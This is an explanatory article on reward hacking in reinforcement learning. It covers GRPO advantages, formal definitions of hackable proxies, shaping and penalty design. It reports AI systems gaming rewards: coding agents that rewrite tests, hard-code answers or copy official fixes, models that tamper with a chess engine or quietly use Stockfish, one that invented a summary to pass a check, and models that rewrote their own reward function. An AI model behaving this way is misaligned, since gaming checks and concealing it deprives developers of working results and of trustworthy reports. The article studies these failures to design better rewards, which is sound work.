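# Penalising reward hacking: how reward functions are designed and tested against exploits

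## How a reward trains a policy, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that it behaves more often in the ways that scored well. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build systems that play Go, play video games or control robots. AI companies now use it to train language models to do mathematics, write code and carry out long jobs on a computer. The score, which researchers call the reward, is usually a rough measure of what the designer wants. If a system can raise its score without doing the task, training tends to teach it to do that, which is usually called reward hacking. A designer can remove the opportunity, or change the reward so that taking the opportunity no longer raises the score.

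OpenAI's introductory course *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines most of the field's standard terms. An agent is anything that acts, such as a simulated boat, a robot arm, or a language model with access to a computer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. One attempt at a task, from first action to last, is a trajectory (also called an "episode" or "rollout"). The agent may collect reward at many points in a trajectory, and the total is the trajectory's return. Both the policy's choices and the world's responses involve chance, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different tries. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all of these trajectories.

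For language models, the return is often just a single reward, given once the answer is complete. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that because this reward scores the whole response, developers in this setting almost never discount later rewards, although they would when training a robot.

The intended objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the number that the computer calculates during training, and the grader is the code or model that calculates it. A grader can be a game's score counter, a second neural network that imitates human preferences, or an ordinary program such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). The training algorithm uses only the grader's output, not the intended objective.

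### From a score to a change in behaviour

Most current reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. In each round, the policy makes some attempts and the grader scores them. For every action in an attempt, the algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more likely. It multiplies the change by a number representing how good the attempt was, then applies the result. The action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in these terms.

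The raw return is a poor choice for the number that scales each update. If an exam is marked from 0 to 100, even a dreadful attempt scores above zero, so training reinforces it, only less than a good attempt. Learning still works on average, but slowly and noisily. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return. The difference, called the advantage, is how far an attempt's reward lies above or below the average. Lambert's textbook shows that such a baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

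The average has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to predict it, often one about as large as the policy itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times (64 times in DeepSeek's own runs), and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

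$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When the grader scores only the final answer, every word of the attempt receives the same advantage, so training encourages or discourages a lucky guess as strongly as sound reasoning in the same attempt. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

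The formula compares attempts only with one another, and *CoRPO* (2025) criticises GRPO for measuring performance this way instead of against absolute correctness. When a grader gives part marks, a wrong answer can score above average because the rest of the group did worse, and so become more likely. Adding ten points to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, does not change any advantage, so a negative reward does not by itself discourage an attempt.

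*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that if all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the spread has the largest effect when nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails, so some researchers drop the division. Lambert's textbook warns that dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions that only one or two attempts get right. On these questions, a group in which one attempt cheats and the others honestly fail has the same rewards as a group in which one attempt solves the problem, so the update is the same.

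### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route rather than for progress around the course, though most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

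The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Here the intended objective was to finish the race, the proxy reward was the points, and the grader was the game's score counter. Circling the lagoon was an exploit, meaning a way to earn reward without achieving the intended objective. The learning process worked correctly. Training made the laps more frequent because they earned more than the alternatives the agent had tried, and it would have done the same for good racing if that had earned more.

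*Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) attributes the CoastRunners case to faulty reward shaping. Shaping rewards an agent for steps along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may take very long to find it. But these extra rewards can change which policy is best. They don't if they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the agent loses on leaving a position what it gained on reaching it, so a closed loop earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets did not meet this condition, because they gave their full reward on every lap.

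Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to prevent this. An agent could learn from demonstrations by people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge its attempts during training, or it could learn from many similar games the common-sense idea that the goal of a race is to finish. They expected problems with this last approach, because an agent that had seen many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

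A more obvious patch would be a bonus for finishing the race. If the bonus were large enough, the best possible policy would finish. But an untrained boat rarely finishes, so it would rarely receive the bonus, and a run that follows the course but ends halfway round would still earn less than the same time spent in the lagoon. Early in training, the exploit would therefore still outscore most attempts to finish.

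### The same fault in coding agents

Coding agents, language models that read and edit software, now learn from rewards with the same weakness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers choose a bug report that a programmer has resolved in a public software project, then restore the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets the report and the old code. When it finishes, the grader checks its work with hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing these tests earns the reward and serves as a proxy for the intended objective, a correct repair.

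This proxy is much more carefully designed than points in a boat game. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, say that developers widely regard the results of such tests as the most reliable signal for this kind of task. Before using a grader, they also confirm that it rejects the broken code and accepts the official fix. But that check covers only two possible submissions, and an agent in training will produce thousands that nobody wrote in advance. *Coding or Cheating?* lists some known exploits: changing or deleting tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, and ending the run early with a report of success.

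Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, directly measured the gap between passing the grader and solving the problem. They trained four small open-weight models with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The grader that supplied the reward had known weaknesses that let a submission make the test program report a pass whatever the code did. They used a second, stricter grader only for checking, not for training. It ran the solution in isolation and compared its outputs with the right answers.

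In one version of the experiment, the instructions to the model described the weaknesses. The pass rate on the leaky grader rose in all four models, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. In another version, the instructions didn't mention cheating, but the models had encountered the relevant facts earlier, in synthetic documents about the test environment. The pass rates on the two graders diverged in that version too. Even the strict pass rates overstate how well two of the models did, because many of their passing solutions hard-coded the expected answers.

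These conditions favoured cheating because the researchers supplied the knowledge and chose problems that the models could seldom solve. On such problems, honest attempts tend to all score zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. The first cheating attempt that passes the grader then has the only positive advantage in its group.

Reward hacking also arises in training when developers do not try to provoke it. During early work on *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied working code that the task's builders had left in the environment, or retrieved the official fix from the project's version history. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls this solution leakage and describes it as a recurring failure in repair tasks. The resulting code may well be correct, but the model has not worked out the repair from the bug report. Training was meant to build that ability, which the agent will need when no published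 fix exists.

The Qwen Team, which gives the fullest numbers, trained a model without monitoring its behaviour and tested it on three versions of SWE-Bench, a standard collection of software repair tasks. On average, 40.22% of attempts passed the tests cleanly, and another 28.57% passed after a detector flagged the agent for taking a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. On SWE-Bench Verified, flagged passes outnumbered clean ones, 41.35% to 36.49%. These figures may overstate the exploits, because some flagged attempts might have passed without the shortcut. The trend during training is stronger evidence, because the overall pass rate could keep rising while the clean pass rate fell sharply. Verma, working with one or a few graphics processors, had a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

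None of this gives the rate of cheating for the best current systems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The reward used in training can still give credit for cheating, even if the finished model rarely cheats.

Another of the Qwen Team's measurements shows why it is hard to tell whether an exploit raises reward. In one body of training data, 59.99% of all attempts passed. The pass rate was 72.34% among attempts in which the agent looked for ready-made solutions, so that shortcut was clearly associated with higher reward. The rate was only 41.47% among attempts that tampered with the testing machinery, but tampering could still raise an agent's reward. Agents may well tamper mostly when they are stuck, and a stuck agent that stays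 honest earns nothing. A 41% pass rate is much better than that, even if some of those passes owed little to the tampering.

OpenAI discovered the lagoon exploit by training a boat that used it, and the Qwen Team found new shortcuts by reading the trajectories of a model already in training. Reward designers would rather find such problems before training begins, so they need a way to check in advance whether an exploit scores lower than an honest failure.

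## What reward hacking, specification gaming and shortcuts each mean

A designer has to decide which behaviour counts as an exploit before checking whether a reward penalises it. The usual terms overlap, and researchers often use them loosely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for instance, gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. The differences matter because changing the reward discourages some of these failures and has no effect on others.

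### Four kinds of failure

Specification gaming means meeting a stated goal literally without achieving its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block into place is difficult, so the agent flipped it over instead, which also raised the bottom face. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. For example, a simulated robot that was learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

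The term also covers systems that don't use reinforcement learning. Victoria Krakovna's public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best. Krakovna reserves the term for clear hacks rather than poor solutions, so an arm that drops the red block would not count.

In its narrower sense, reward hacking happens only while a reward is training the policy, as it was with the CoastRunners boat. The underlying idea dates back at least to Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy and holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking as one of five research problems in AI safety.

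*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising machine behaviour, many of them first-hand. In one, agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some enemy shields recharge, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them again. The same reward would have been harmless against enemies whose shields stayed down, so a designer has to judge a reward function together with its environment.

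Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass may learn to recognise grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment with the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end, and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises Di Langosco and colleagues' 2022 definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy behaves as if it were pursuing a goal but earns little of the true reward.

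In these cases the training signal was correct. Every picture with the label "cow" showed a cow, and the CoinRun agent earned its reward by reaching the coin. A bigger or smaller reward for the coin would not have helped, because running to the end and fetching the coin earned the same amount on every training level. The designers needed more varied levels. (Reports on coding agents use "shortcut" more loosely, for any way round the work, such as looking up the original fix.)

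Tampering with the grader means changing the process that produces the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking and gives the examples of interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the reward. A coding agent tampers with the grader if it rewrites the tests, but not if it hacks the reward by copying the expected answers into its program. The StarCraft agents also hacked the reward without changing the grader.

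The line between tampering and other exploits is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the effects of tampering appear in the state it examines. If the grader can detect changes to a test file, it can score an edit to that file like any other action. Krakovna and colleagues describe a harder case, a traffic system whose reward depends on satisfying its users. It could give good directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, but the second changes the preferences that the reward was meant to measure.

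Learning milder exploits can also lead to tampering. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the finding striking, but notes that it happened in fewer than one percent of attempts and that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

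### Gaming outside training

A model can also game a specification when it isn't being trained on a reward. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave trained language models a set of small tasks stored in text files, one of which was empty. They told the models that a loose automatic check would look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary that would pass.

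That run did not change the model's parameters, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some researchers use the term only for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. They call the behaviour specification gaming instead, and say the action must be one that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on some evaluation.

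The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names for two meanings of the term. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" occurs in training when a policy earns high reward through behaviour that the developers would rather not have rewarded. "Task gaming" is cheating on a task that someone has described to the model. The two often occur together, as when a coding agent learns in training to special-case the tests. But a model that learns to flatter people because human raters like flattery has exploited its reward without cheating on any stated task. A model can also learn task gaming from documents about reward hacking, without any faulty reward.

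The meaning of "reward hacking" affects what a designer can infer from a model that cheats in a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for any cheating on its tasks. In a footnote quoted by readers in the discussion of *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR says that the models get no reward from its scores and explains the cheating as a habit learned from rewards in training. The essay's author accepts this as one possible cause but thinks METR's results do not establish it. Training on sound rewards might instead have taught the models to persist at all costs, which might then have led them to cheat.

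Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed specifications more often. This kind of training therefore seems to raise the rate, but the comparison doesn't show whether faulty rewards or sound ones were responsible. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found similar behaviour in simple grid-world games, where leading models earned high visible scores while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, without any training on the games.

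### When is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which stands for the intended objective. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

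A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy's expected return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

A proxy reward is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. It may give every policy the same return, which makes it "trivial" and useless for training, or it may rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, which makes the two rewards "equivalent". The question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

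Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is one point for each clean room. The designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, it has eight possible policies. The proxy is unhackable among these eight because a policy that scores higher on it must clean at least one more of the attic and bedroom, and can lose at most one point in the kitchen, so its true reward is never lower.

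If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy fails. Cleaning only the attic now earns one proxy point and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns none, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

The proxy that omits only the kitchen was safe for the eight policies, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, even though neither reward has changed. One policy cleans only the kitchen every day, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Another rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 2/6 on the proxy and 3/6 on the true reward. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but does half as much cleaning on average.

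The general reason is that expected return is a weighted sum. For each state *s* and action *a*, let *F*^π(*s*, *a*) be the number of times that policy π is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted if later rewards are. These are the policy's visit counts, and

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The reward function *R* sets the weights, and the policy affects the total only through its visit counts. We can therefore treat the visit counts as coordinates and each policy as a point in space. The robot needs three coordinates, one for how often it cleans each room.

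In this space, a reward function corresponds to the direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards point in different directions, some move will raise one return and lower the other. For example, if the robot cleans the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.01 and the true return falls by 0.01, which is a hack. When the robot can use any probabilities, small adjustments of this kind are always available unless the two rewards point the same way, and so are equivalent, or one of them is constant.

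Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that includes all the small variations around some policy. The problem remains if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic, because both sets still include such variations.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, so we can turn the direction of the true reward a little without reordering policies that have clearly different returns. If we keep turning, two of them will eventually tie, and beyond that their order will reverse. Stopping at the tie gives a proxy that no longer distinguishes those two policies but doesn't reverse any pair. The robot's proxy arises in this way. As the kitchen's weight falls from 1 to 0, none of the eight policies overtakes one that is truly better. At 0, cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning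 the attic and the kitchen, and below 0, the robot would earn more by leaving the kitchen dirty. This method doesn't work for the set of all stochastic policies, because some pairs are so close to a tie that even the smallest change in direction reverses them.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that every finite set containing two policies with different visit counts allows a proxy of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, treated as points, must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies fails this condition because two points always lie on one line. Any two non-trivial rewards rank the two policies either the same way or opposite ways, so the rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

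The finite case gives little reassurance about modern systems, whose neural networks can take on a continuous range of action probabilities. But calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, because one wrongly ordered pair of policies is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict. Their definition even counts a policy that does great good while scoring badly on the proxy, although training on a narrow task is unlikely to produce one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that hackability does not tell us whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, based on whether the proxy's best policy does worse than a chosen reference policy.

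The theorem shows that no imperfect proxy is safe against every stochastic policy. A designer can still test a weaker requirement, that a particular exploit earns less reward than a particular honest attempt.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The formal definition takes the true reward as given. In practice, someone has to say what the intended objective was, which is sometimes hard.

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo broke convention in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, though players learn to use that move only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, recalls that some Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals have since adopted the idea.

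Nobody had intended AlphaGo's Move 37, and it helped the program's score. It therefore meets both of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' conditions for specification gaming, if they are read literally. Their definition excludes the move only if "unintended" means unwanted rather than just unforeseen. AlphaGo's designers wanted the program to win by legal moves, and it did. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and say that no objective method separates the two kinds. They add that the verdict depends on the purpose. If a researcher uses a video game only to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, an agent that finds a loophole has succeeded.

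Gaming is harder to judge when a task's tests contradict its text. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built such a task from ordinary programming problems by making one unit test expect a wrong output. The model had three tries and saw the expected and actual outputs after each. The researchers counted a submission as gaming if it passed every test, including the wrong one. The model could instead enter a command to stop without submitting, and its instructions mentioned noticing a mistake as a reason to do so. This honest alternative weakens the objection that a programmer who supplies tests wants code that passes them.

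If a developer accidentally trained a model on this task, a correct program would fail and a program with a special case for the faulty test would pass. The exploit would therefore earn more reward than an honest attempt, whether or not that attempt succeeded. Lowering the reward for failure would widen the gap. The developer would have to repair the test or reward the model for reporting the contradiction.

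### The chess experiments

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns chess. In February 2025 TIME reported on a study in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had seven language models play a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tampered with their opponent so that it forfeited the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only when the researchers prompted them. Morris (2025) adds in *Sore loser* that o1-preview sometimes got help from Stockfish, the engine it was playing. A later OpenAI model, o3, hacked the game in 88% of runs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026).

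Critics of the study answered that changing a game file is not always cheating, since a programmer might do it to see how an engine behaves in a lost position. The models had wide access to the computer and were told to win, so they might reasonably have taken the exercise for a puzzle about the computer. The study's defenders replied that the rules of chess are well known, and that other models in the same situation followed them. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the models that followed the rules were mostly older and may not have thought of changing the file. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* criticises the study's prompts and its imprecise definition of the behaviour, and rates the evidence as "weakly plausible".

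*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 on how much the wording matters. The experiment repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was told in the prompt that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. It had access to a copy of Stockfish and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, but never mentioned this in its final answer.

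Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not forbid the engine. In five games with this definition, Astra read the file first, never used the engine, and lost every time. Hoang later tried 41 variants of the prompt and ran fresh tests of the most promising. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" was almost enough by itself, and Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. With a file that read only "Your own knowledge", Astra used it in three out of ten.

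Hoang concludes that the original test does not show a model knowingly breaking a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably consider them part of its ability. Astra's losses support this conclusion. The scoring rule was the same in both versions, so Astra could still have won by using the engine, but it accepted a score of zero instead, which a model trying to win at any cost would not have done.

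But the experiment does not show how Astra understood the original wording. Astra may have believed that the engine was allowed, or it may have recognised that the test was probably meant to exclude the engine and used it because the prompt did not rule it out. Under either explanation, we would expect heavy use with the vague prompt, little use with the precise one, and possibly the same silence about the engine. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the evaluator most likely wanted to measure would help to distinguish the two.

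Replying to Hoang, Brendan Long objected that an experimenter can try dozens of phrasings and keep the one that works, but someone who relies on a model needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. For that person, a model that works only with exactly the right wording is a problem even if all its interpretations are defensible.

### Blame and intent

The chess dispute reflects a more general complaint, that calling behaviour "hacking", "gaming" or "cheating" blames the agent for the designer's error. This complaint is fair for the older examples. Krakovna and colleagues themselves attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels, killing monsters for points. The agents had no information indicating that they were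 meant to go deeper.

The definitions don't require the agent to be at fault. Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two rankings of policies and makes no reference to what an agent knows. Under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, Astra's use of the engine counts as gaming if the evaluator wanted to measure unaided play, however Astra interpreted the prompt. A critic can therefore accept the label and still blame the prompt. The label alone does not show that the model would also break rules it had understood.

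Current language models have read a great deal about what people want, and can often tell what a task is for. *Every Model Cheats* cites a finding by METR that models which hacked its tasks showed awareness that users would not want this. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit particular features of a task, gaming fell substantially but did not stop. An ambiguous prompt cannot explain the gaming that remained, or why Hu and colleagues' models learned exploits that their instructions forbade.

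The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a model misread the task or ignored its purpose. Clearer wording helps with a misreading, as it did with Astra. If a model understands the purpose and cheats anyway, training may have rewarded cheating, in which case the rewards need to change. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* warns that changing the rewards may not be enough, because cheating can have other causes. It suggests making models more willing to admit failure when a task is too hard. Rewards discourage this when they score a successful cheat above an honest failure.

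## When a low score is a penalty

Suppose a coding agent cannot solve its task. It can cheat, submit an honest attempt that fails, or do nothing. A high reward for honest success does not affect its choice among these options, so the cheat has to earn less than the other two. Here, a reward *penalises* an exploit only if the exploit earns less than both an honest failure and doing nothing, and both of those earn less than an honest success. A reward that places the exploit between honest failure and honest success only *scores it lower* than honest success. This is a working definition, and many papers use "penalty" for any number that a designer subtracts from the reward.

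The difference affects training results. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) deducted points from a coding model's reward when a detector flagged a shortcut. When the maximum deduction was half the reward for passing, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, compared with 82% with no deduction. When the maximum was ten times the reward for passing, the share fell to 3%.

A negative score works as a penalty only if better behaviour scores higher. For example, if a simulated car loses 1 point for every step, needs 20 steps to reach its destination and earns 5 points on arrival, a perfect drive scores 5 − 20 = −15. If an immediate crash ends the attempt with a total of −10, training favours the crash.

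Raising the arrival bonus from 5 to 15 points lifts the perfect drive to −5, above the crash. But a car that drives for 20 steps without arriving, or sits still for as long, returns −20. The reward now scores the crash lower than success without penalising it, and a beginner that seldom arrives would still learn to crash. To penalise the crash, the designer has to make it cost more than 20 points, or reduce the charge for each step. (Comparing a crash with an idle car is also a standard test of driving rewards.)

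Adding the same number to every attempt's return doesn't change how the attempts rank, but adding it to every step can, because longer attempts collect it more often. If the designer adds 2 points to each step, the car earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1. It then scores more by driving round the block indefinitely than by crashing or arriving.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Shaping, which rewards steps along the way to a goal, often creates loops of this kind. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it was approaching the goal and losing none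 when it was riding away.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add shaping without creating such loops. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′, the shaping reward is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

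Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the undiscounted case γ is 1, and the shaping reward is simply the gain in potential. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A collects

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

Around any loop, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these rewards sum to zero regardless of the loop's length or the values the designer chose. Under this rule, the bicycle would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal in each circle as it gained riding toward it.

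Over a whole trajectory, the potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the last minus the first. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where an attempt can end, shaping adds −Φ(start) to the return, an amount the agent cannot change. Policies that begin in the same state therefore keep their order and the differences between their returns. With discounting, the factor γ in the formula makes the discounted terms cancel too.

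Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a small version of the bicycle problem. An agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point for each move before the last. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining 1 point per round trip by shuttling between two positions. If the designer instead makes the potential rise by 3 points with each position towards the goal, a step back loses 4 points. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

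Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal under a reward with potential-based shaping if and only if it is optimal under the original reward. They also proved that any other kind of shaping can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer who uses another kind has to know something more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) later showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the learner Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value. This estimate guides where the learner looks first, and the learner can correct it from experience.

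A good hint estimates how much return is still to come. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the return from the rest of the journey.

Potential-based shaping does not penalise anything, because its guarantee preserves the ranking of policies even when that ranking is bad. Suppose the car's potential is minus the number of steps left to its destination, starting at −20, and becomes zero once the attempt is over. The perfect drive then collects 20 points of shaping and ends on 5 instead of −15. But the crash also takes the potential from −20 to zero, so it collects the same 20 points and ends on 10, still 5 points ahead of the perfect drive.

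A designer can also undo a penalty by building it from potentials. Suppose the potential is 10 points lower off the road than on it. A car loses 10 points when it leaves the road and gains them back when it returns, so it receives no net penalty for cutting across the grass. A real penalty has to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

### What GRPO does to a penalty

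The comparison so far used returns, but GRPO trains on advantages. An advantage is a reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The table lists advantages for groups of four.

| Group | Rewards | Honest success | Each honest failure | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures, exploit with part marks | 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Three failures, exploit with penalty *p* | 0, 0, 0, −*p* | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
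| One success, two failures, exploit with part marks | 1, 0, 0, 0.3 | +1.65 | −0.80 | −0.06 |
| One success, two failures, small penalty | 1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| One success, two failures, large penalty | 1, 0, 0, −10 | +0.72 | +0.50 | −1.72 |
| Four exploits with the same penalty | −10, −10, −10, −10 | – | – | 0 |

Training can reinforce an exploit that earns 0.3 even though a success would earn 1. The exploit's advantage is slightly negative when the group includes a success, but +1.73 when every other attempt fails. On tasks the policy rarely solves, the partial reward therefore reinforces the exploit almost every time it appears.

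If the exploit earns less than the failures, its advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is a tenth of a point or a thousand points. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty, so dividing by it cancels the penalty's size. In a group of *G* attempts, a lone exploit among identical failures gets an advantage of ±√(*G* − 1), which is about ±7.9 for the groups of 64 that DeepSeek used.

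*OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The table divides the sum of squared differences by four, and programs that divide by three get 1.50 instead of 1.73. Many programs also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a penalty as small as that constant would have less effect.

The size of the penalty does matter when the group contains a success. With a penalty of 1, honest failures get an advantage of zero and the success gets 1.41. With a penalty of 10, the exploit lowers the average so much that the failures get a positive advantage too. The gap between success and failure shrinks to 0.22, and the two failures together get a larger advantage than the one success. Training still discourages the exploit, but in that group it barely teaches the policy to solve the task. The harm fades if exploits become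 rare, because groups without one are unaffected.

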